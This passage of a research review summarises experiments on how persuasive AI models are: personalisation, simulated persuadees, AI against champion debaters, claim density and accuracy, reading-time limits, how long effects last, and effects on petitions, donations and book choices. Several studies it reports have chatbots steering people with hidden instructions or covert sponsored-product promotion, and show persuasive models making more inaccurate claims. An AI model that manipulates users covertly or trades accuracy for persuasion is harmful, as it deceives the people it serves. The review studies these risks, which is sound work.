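The 2025 study tested three forms of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the others, the researchers used this information, along with details such as age, education and party, in fine-tuning or in the reward model. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No form added more than one point.

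Other experiments with AI have also mostly found little benefit from tailoring messages to individual readers. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for individual readers were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages either, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) among the studies that found limited or no benefit, or a benefit only in some contexts.

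Two results seem to point the other way. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) matched political advertisements to people's personalities and estimated that better matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement rather than measuring whether their opinions changed.

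The other result comes from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. If the human had an even chance, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%. The figure compares an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people.

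Personalisation can help only if different arguments persuade different people. The small effects of personalisation therefore fit Coppock's finding that people of different parties respond to the same information in similar ways.

Even so, 0.43 points probably underestimates the value of tailoring. A model without any personal information can still respond to what the person types, so the comparison only measures the value of knowing some facts in advance. Those facts were also fairly basic. The experiments did not test an assistant that had talked with someone every day for a year and so knew far more about them.

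### The cost of learning from real people

When developers train a model to solve maths problems or write code, a computer can check most of its answers, so the model can practise millions of times at little cost. To check whether a model has changed someone's mind, developers have to find real people and ask their opinion before and after they talk with it.

The 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model took more than 8,000 hours of people's time, if each lasted nine minutes, the average in the 2025 study. Each conversation also gave the model very little information, because people's ratings change for many reasons unrelated to the AI. By a rough calculation from the study's margins of error, a researcher would need about 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models. A developer making many small improvements would therefore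 struggle to tell which ones worked.

Money and time set this limit, and a determined company could raise it a lot. A company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people has far more conversations than any research team. But few of those conversations record people's opinions before and after, so the company would have to start asking for ratings or guess from what people wrote whether their opinions changed.

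### Simulated persuadees

Developers could avoid this cost by training a persuader on simulated people, usually played by another language model, as researchers have begun to do. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the persuader earns a reward after each turn based on how far the simulated person's belief has moved. The trained persuader also did well against simulated people it had not met in training. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a similar approach in which the persuader also estimates the simulated person's personality. It leaves tests with real users to future work.

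Success at persuading simulated people is useful only if they change their minds as real people do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a system called PersuasionTrace to check this. They had people talk with GPT-5 and rate their belief after every message, instead of only at the start and end. They sorted 84 people by the pattern of their ratings and found two groups of similar size. One group moved by only about 4 points on average. The other moved by about 44, mostly early in the conversation, and some of that change faded before the end. An average of 10 or 20 points may therefore describe very few people.

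Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. For the claim "social media are making people stupid", one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims and identifies the beliefs each claim affects. How much the system raises or lowers their probabilities depends on how relevant the claim is and on whether this simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

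The researchers compared this system with a language model that only played a person and one that also had a description of the network.

| Test | Bayesian network | Plain language model | Language model with description | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation seemed (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a real person's beliefs (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
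| Extra movement from bare assertion, compared with GPT-5's arguments | −7 points | +8 points | +10 points | not tested |

The judge in the first row was another language model, which makes that result less impressive. The second row is a harder test, in which the researchers started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of a similar person. The figure for real people is the error from using one person to predict another. All four numbers are nearly the same, and they come from 76 people and a single topic, so they don't show that the Bayesian network predicts people better than a plain language model does.

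The third row shows a serious fault in the plain language models. For this test, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. This moved the language models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, GPT-5 moved the plain model by less than a point, while repetition moved it by 89. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came second against the plain language model, first against the language model with the description, and last against the Bayesian network.

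A persuader trained on the plain language model could therefore learn that repeating itself works, and then fail with real people. Testing it on other simulated people might not reveal the problem, since they could share the same weakness. The Bayesian network avoids this mistake but may make others, and the researchers had to build a separate one for each of their 27 topics. They have not yet tested whether a persuader trained on the network does better with humans.

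Simulation can still save some human effort. The reward model in the 2025 study was also a rough simulator, because it predicted how people would respond, and using it changed real people's minds further. It had learned from tens of thousands of real conversations, whereas a plain language model has only its general training. A developer could train a persuader against a reward model like this, test the persuader on a few thousand new people and use their responses to correct the reward model's mistakes. Each round would need far fewer people than putting a human in every practice conversation.

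## Information volume, expert human persuaders and the limit of reading time

People have practised persuasion for thousands of years, so the best human persuaders might already be close to any limit set by human psychology. If so, no amount of training would make an AI much more persuasive than they are. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good test of this idea because the AI competed against champion debaters and professional canvassers who were paid to win.

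### AI against the best human persuaders

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity. In the attitude experiments, each persuadee rated one of ten British policy proposals and then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The wording of each proposal included a drawback, such as more people in demanding jobs working into their late 60s if the state pension age were raised. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

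The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence but gave them no extra training in persuasion.

The human persuaders in the first experiment came from three groups. The first was a representative sample of 132 British online workers. The second came from a tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI, which gave them 87 persuaders. The third was 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

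For a later experiment, the team hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
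| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

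Because a group average can hide a few exceptional individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. None was above the AI's average, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about 4 points below it. The method pulls every estimate towards the group's average, because a person who has held only ten or twenty conversations may have been lucky, so it would also make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would have produced if every human had been as good as the AI.

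These persuaders' best performance was therefore not the upper limit of persuasion, and it may not have been the upper limit for humans either. The persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople or politicians might do better. The chat software also blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also stopped persuaders from pasting in prepared evidence.

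### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, which is about 34 words a minute. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly. To test how much this difference mattered, the researchers included an AI limited to the debaters' pace in the second experiment. Its replies arrived after about 92 seconds and averaged about 51 words. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the running average matched.

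The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (plus or minus about 1.6). The full-speed AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half exchanges, so the full-speed AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking for longer.

At equal speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That is a remarkable level of skill, but "superhuman" is a slightly misleading word for the AI's performance in these chats, because most of its lead over the debaters came from writing far more in the same time.

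The test changed both the length of the replies and the wait for them. Someone who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest, and a version with short, instant replies would have shown how much the wait mattered. The persuadees' ratings suggest that length mattered more. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human.

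### Counting claims

An automated fact-checker counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a figure for what pensions cost the government. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims each group of persuaders made, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, which included both humans and AIs. After they adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

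In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had already tested eight sets of instructions for models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing, or to appeal to the person's moral values, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. This is almost the reverse of the doorstep experiments, where exchanging stories worked and arguments alone didn't.

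Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers call the number of claims in a conversation its information density, although the number isn't adjusted for the conversation's length. Differences in information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the models with their developers' own post-training.

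These are strong correlations, but neither study randomly assigned the number of claims by itself. An instruction to use facts also changes a model's tone and the length of its replies. The 89% in the 2026 study comes from a handful of group averages, and word count might have fitted them about as well.

Two results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In the 2025 study, choosing replies with a reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for less than 0.4 of the 2.3 points. In the 2026 study, the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI, which made 12 claims per conversation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, or 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. The debaters either chose better facts or persuaded people partly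 in other ways.

### More claims and less accuracy

The 2025 team also had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the study's conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

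| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information | −0.7 points (may be chance) | −2.5 points |

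Asking for facts also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The last two rows of the table count against the obvious explanation, which is that false claims are persuasive. One change made a model less accurate without making it more persuasive, and the other made models more accurate without clearly making them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that conditions with more false claims were more persuasive.

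The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers another explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), its own account of the study. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker or less accurate material. On this view, making many claims causes both the persuasion and the errors.

The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study fit this account. The 500 with the highest predicted effects averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in a highly persuasive conversation, and 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one. The number of accurate claims more than tripled, but about a third of the additional claims were inaccurate. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 29.7% for the inaccurate share and 26.5 points, instead of the published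 26.1, for the effect on opponents.)

The evidence that falsehood is a by-product is fairly good for policy debates. The direct test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate made only another 2.5% of claims inaccurate. The conclusion doesn't apply to false conspiracy theories, which GPT-4o promoted much less effectively when it had to be accurate.

A high volume of claims also does not always mean low accuracy. In the 2026 study, all the models had instructions to argue with information, but some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

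### How much more a person could read

If information is what persuades people, an AI's next step would be to provide more of it. Two illustrative calculations from the 2026 figures suggest how much persuasion this might add.

The first assumes that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and gained 4.2 points, so each doubling added about 2.6 points. The slowed AI matched the coached debaters' 9.7 points, which gives the curve a starting point:

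persuasive effect = 9.7 + 2.6 × log₂(claims ÷ 12)

On this curve, one more claim adds 0.3 points when the persuader has already made 12, and 0.1 points when it has made 37. The 0.3 matches the 0.30 points per claim in the 2025 study, where most conversations had fewer claims. The estimate of 2.6 points per doubling is uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 4.2 points, it could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4, and a line from the coached debaters to the full-speed AI would give only about 1.4.

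Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The eye stops four or five times a second and sees only about seven or eight letters clearly at each stop, so nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

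Six replies of 294 words come to 1,764 words. At 238 words a minute, they take about seven and a half minutes to read, or just over half of a 14-minute conversation. A slow reader would need ten minutes and a fast reader would need six. The person being persuaded spends the rest of the time thinking and typing.

The AI had so much room to overtake human debaters because a person typing 34 words a minute is writing for someone who can read seven times as fast, so the reader mostly waits. The AI removed nearly all of that waiting. Generating text even faster doesn't help once it arrives faster than the reader can read it.

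Longer replies can use more of the persuadee's time, but little is left. If the persuadee did nothing but read for the full 14 minutes, they could read about 3,300 words, a little less than twice what the AI sent. On the illustrative curve, that would add at most 2.4 points, and the persuadee would have no time to reply. If the AI uses the same number of words per claim, a larger gain requires more time, as the table shows.

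| Claims | Predicted effect | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13.9 points | 7 minutes |
| 74 | 16.5 points | 15 minutes |
| 148 | 19.1 points | 30 minutes |
| 296 | 21.7 points | 1 hour |

The curve has no upper limit, but each further 2.6 points takes twice as much reading as the last. People can skim, but then they take in less of what the AI wrote.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, a news article about the 2026 study, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI is likely to become even more persuasive because it wins through its range of knowledge and its speed, and both keep improving. This is plausible for knowledge but probably wrong for speed, at least in typed conversation, because AI already writes faster than people can read.

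### Whether persuasion has already levelled off

The best conditions in the 2025 study moved people 15.9 points with 22.5 claims. A year later, newer models moved people about 14 points with 37 claims. At first sight, AI persuasion seems to have levelled off or even declined despite better models and more information.

The comparison is biased against the newer models. The 15.9-point figure comes from conversations chosen because their combination of model, instructions and training looked the most persuasive, while the 14-point figure is an average over several ordinary models. The 2025 average for information-based instructions, 10.6 points, is a closer match in one respect, and persuasion has risen relative to it. But that average includes small open models that could not have been expected to do well.

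The studies also asked people about different issues. The 2025 team used about 700, most of them drafted by an AI or taken from polls. The 2026 study used only ten, and the debaters had picked the ones they could argue most persuasively, which may have increased the effects. Each proposal also included a drawback, which may have reduced the effects because persuadees had already considered one objection when they gave their first answer. The control group had a non-political chat in 2026, but simply had no persuasive conversation in 2025. Any of these differences could change the results by a point or two, which is as large as the gap that needs explaining.

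Comparing models within the 2026 study avoids most of these problems. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, as the best performer throughout, ahead of its predecessor Opus 4.1. This suggests progress between generations, but a ranking doesn't measure the size of the gain. But the average AI effect was about 13 to 14 points in all three attitude experiments, with no meaningful difference between them. The newest models did not exist when the first experiment began, so if they were much more persuasive, the later averages should have been higher.

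Persuasiveness is most likely still rising, but slowly, for models not trained to persuade. This fits the reading-time calculation, but it would also fit a psychological ceiling slightly above 14 points. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving people twice as long with the same AI. The effect should grow by a couple of points if reading time is the limit, but barely change if there is a psychological ceiling.

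### Ways past the reading limit

An AI could make more claims in the same number of words. The slowed AI made roughly one claim every 27 words, while the full-speed AI made one about every 50. If the full-speed AI matched the slowed AI's rate, 1,764 words would contain about 65 claims, which would add about 2 points on the illustrative curve. But some of the words between claims explain why a fact matters, so cutting them might make each claim less persuasive.

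Choosing better claims looks more promising. The reward model in the 2025 study improved persuasion with hardly any additional claims, and the coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. A persuader that could tell which facts would change a particular person's mind would need fewer of them. But so far, giving models basic personal information in advance has added less than half a point on average. The gains also depend on having something new to tell people. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

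An AI could also persuade people by speaking, and the technology is ready. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes the voice models that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in July 2026, which listen and speak at the same time and pass hard questions to a stronger model in the background. But speech delivers facts more slowly than text. Brysbaert puts the usual pace of an audiobook at 140 to 180 words a minute, so the AI's 1,764 words would take about 11 minutes to hear instead of seven and a half to read.

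An AI can talk faster than a narrator, but the listener's comprehension soon becomes the limit. One review that Brysbaert cites found that comprehension declines slowly up to about 275 words a minute and more quickly after that. Another study put the ideal speed for radio news full of information at only 170 words a minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading and listening directly and found that people's reading speed is very similar to the speed at which they listen most efficiently. Both limits probably come from how fast people understand language, so changing the format would not remove them.

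Speech could reduce AI's lead over people. A debater who types 34 words a minute can speak four or five times as fast, while an AI has to speak more slowly than it writes. If volume explains most of the AI's advantage, the gap should be much smaller in a spoken debate, where the AI would have to rely on knowing more. Speech might also help a persuader convey warmth or a sense of personal contact, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these benefits are small. In one study, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and in another, careful, nonjudgmental listening during a video conversation did not increase persuasion.

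The remaining option is longer contact, the only one that directly adds reading time. An assistant that someone uses every day could return to a subject for ten minutes a week and reach an hour of argument in six weeks. It is unknown whether the effects would add up, since people forget between conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among what researchers still need to test. At the AI's current rate, an hour of reading would also require nearly 300 claims about a subject such as the state pension age. A model that already makes more mistakes when it has to produce 25 would probably run out of accurate and relevant claims long before the hour was up.

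## How long persuasion lasts and whether it changes behaviour

An assistant that returned to a subject every week could build up a large effect only if some of the effect of each conversation lasted until the next. Most AI experiments can't show whether it would, because people rated their views within minutes of the conversation. A few research teams have surveyed their participants again weeks or months later, and the results depend heavily on the topic.

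### Follow-ups from three weeks to ten months

The most lasting effect comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In the first experiment, 774 believers then talked with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes, either about the theory or about a neutral topic. The model's arguments against the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale. Over the next two months, average belief changed by only 0.03 points (with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way). Belief in other conspiracy theories, which most of the conversations did not discuss, fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points lower after two months.

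Changes in policy opinions fade faster. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o about a political issue, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that unauthorised immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. After five weeks, 57% of the AI's effect and 56% of the video's remained.

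In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who, five to ten months earlier, had talked with an AI or a human about British policy proposals. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The average effect of all the human persuaders, from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

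Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tracked how one persuasive effect faded in a pilot for the main experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week, and 0.03 after nine weeks. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the shape of the decline is only approximate.

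| Subject | Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | AI | 2 months | about 100% |
| Tuition and benefits for immigrants | AI | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Tuition and benefits for immigrants | Human on video | 5 weeks | 56% |
| British political issues | AI | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Social media and mental health | AI | 3 weeks | 58% |
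| Social media and mental health | AI | 9 weeks | 16% |
| British policy proposals | AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policy proposals | Humans, expert and ordinary | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early result on spoken conversations about hypothetical party preferences. The AI's effect was only 0.8% after one week, but the document doesn't give the immediate effect in the same unit, so readers can't calculate what share of it lasted.

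The last two rows of the table don't show that AI's effects last longer than humans' effects. Given the margin of error, anywhere from none to about a quarter of the human persuaders' effect may have lasted. Among the same people, AI's lead over humans fell from 5.6 points right after the conversations to 1.5 points at the follow-up.

The figures for British policy don't fit a constant rate of forgetting either. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 in five months. So most of the loss seems to come early, and the rest fades slowly. Perhaps a few people change their minds for good while the others drift back to their old view. That would fit the experiment with PersuasionTrace, in which about half the people moved a long way and the others hardly at all. But we can't tell from an average whether the people who moved a long way kept their new opinion.

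### Why beliefs about conspiracies lasted longer

Costello and colleagues think the effect they found lasted because people had considered the arguments carefully. Psychologists call this the central route to persuasion, as opposed to the peripheral route, where people respond to superficial cues and soon change back. But the conversations about British policy were also full of facts and arguments, and most of their effect disappeared.

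The comparison between AI and human persuaders doesn't fit the theory well either. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less time to think of objections than a human's short, slow ones. If so, AI's effects should have faded faster, but the researchers saw no sign that they did.

How long persuasion lasts may depend more on the kind of belief. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, such as that someone stole the 2020 presidential election. Once a person learns that the main evidence for it is wrong, they have little reason to return to the theory, even after forgetting the details of the conversation. An opinion on the state pension age depends on weighing many considerations. An AI can add several on one side, but the person will forget some of them and hear new ones on the other.

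The social media pilot gives some support to this explanation. After eight weeks, people who had heard the case for social media still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider it harmful. Their opinion on whether it does more good than harm had returned to where it would have been otherwise. But this is one question out of five, Velez and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and a week later the difference on that question was no longer clear.

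The conspiracy study differed in other ways that could have made its effect last. People chose the theory themselves and wrote down their reasons for believing it, which the AI then answered. In the policy experiments, researchers assigned the issue. Most news coverage also contradicts conspiracy theories, so believers who changed their minds would often have seen coverage that supported their new view. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The conspiracy study ended after two months, so its effect could have faded later.

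No one knows how long a false belief lasts after an AI has persuaded someone of it. In the 2026 experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, the researchers corrected every participant before the session ended.

### People who don't come back

Every follow-up loses participants. The share who did not respond was 14% in the conspiracy study, 34% in the study on immigrants' tuition, and 31% in the September 2026 follow-up.

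Dropout before a follow-up survey can distort the results if people who were persuaded are more likely to return. Suppose a conversation moves half of the participants by 20 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 10, and nobody's opinion changes afterwards. If everyone who moved returns but only half of the others do, the average among those who return is 13.3 points, so the effect seems to have grown.

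Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the same people's immediate and later answers, which would give 13.3 points both times. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 and again in 2026. But the method can't show what happened to people who didn't answer the second time. They may have paid less attention to the conversation and forgotten it sooner.

A cautious estimate assumes that everyone who did not return went back to their original view. Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.7 points under this assumption. By a rough calculation, the same assumption lowers the share of the AI's effect that remained in the tuition study from 57% to about 37%, and the AI's effect in the 2026 follow-up from 1.9 points to about 1.3. The contrast between conspiracy theories and policies remains even under this assumption.

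It would be a more serious problem if the groups returned at different rates, because they would no longer be comparable. In the 2026 follow-up, people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates. AI's lead also held when the researchers reweighted the data and when they made extreme assumptions about the people who did not return. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they used the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

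### Raising money for a charity

It matters less that an opinion fades if the person has already acted on it. The last experiment in the 2026 study measured action through donations to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Afterwards, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

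Compared with a chat about something non-political, talking with the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and talking with a canvasser increased them by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, so the AI could still have had up to a third of its original lead. The charity kept the money from the first donation, so the fading would matter mainly to fundraisers who want regular donors.

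### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, an AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

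| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

The result for clicks was no longer clear when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The evidence of an effect was therefore weakest for the action that took the most effort. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that all of these actions were fairly easy, and that the results may not apply to harder ones, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

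The researchers also measured how much people's support for the petition changed, and found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes more also won more signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies' effects on signing also differed by only 7.5 points, and part of that difference was noise.

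The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, an AI told to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for an AI with other instructions, but both won about the same number of signatures. In the second, the factual strategy changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies added 23.7.

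A likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among existing supporters. An opponent whose support rises from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their mind a lot but still has no reason to sign. A supporter at 6 needs only a prompt and a convenient opportunity. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. The vaccine chatbot in Chinese schools also seems to have worked by mobilisation, since it helped willing parents to act but made few others willing.

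If this is right, the limit on reading time matters less for behaviour than for attitudes, because an AI doesn't need dozens of facts to mobilise a supporter. But it can only mobilise supporters who wouldn't have acted anyway. If 60 people in 100 support a petition and 35 of them would sign it without prompting, mobilisation can add at most 25 signatures. To get more, the AI would first have to persuade some of the other 40 to support the petition.

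The intention-behaviour gap in health research may not be a reliable guide to AI persuasion, because the petition results show that an AI can sometimes change behaviour without changing attitudes much. An experiment that measures only attitudes could overestimate one persuader's effect on behaviour and underestimate another's.

### Choosing a product

Persuasion is easier in shopping, because the customer already intends to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked with one of five leading AI models.

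| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The labels made no clear difference. Secrecy reduced the AI's influence by about a third, but the AI still had much more influence than the search page. Only 22.3% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias.

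Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no detectable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the cash. But about two-thirds of people gave up their book even when no AI had tried to persuade them. Most participants therefore valued their book at less than $1, and steering people between two such books is a much smaller effect than making them want one.

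This kind of influence could still be profitable for a seller. If 35% of people keep their book whether or not it is sponsored, about 8 in 100 would end up with a sponsored book after using the search page, compared with about 21 in 100 after talking with the persuasive chatbot. Total sales would not increase, but more of the books sold would be sponsored.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their mind. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, a drop that could have been chance. The experiment measured whether people changed their choice after learning of the manipulation, but not whether the choice lasted over time or whether anyone later read the book.

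### Whether repetition could offset fading

An effect that fades is different from one that has reached a ceiling, because more conversations could offset the fading. Suppose someone talks with an AI once a month, each conversation adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect is 13 points after the first conversation, 18.2 after the second and 20.3 after the third. It levels off at about 21.7, where each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last.

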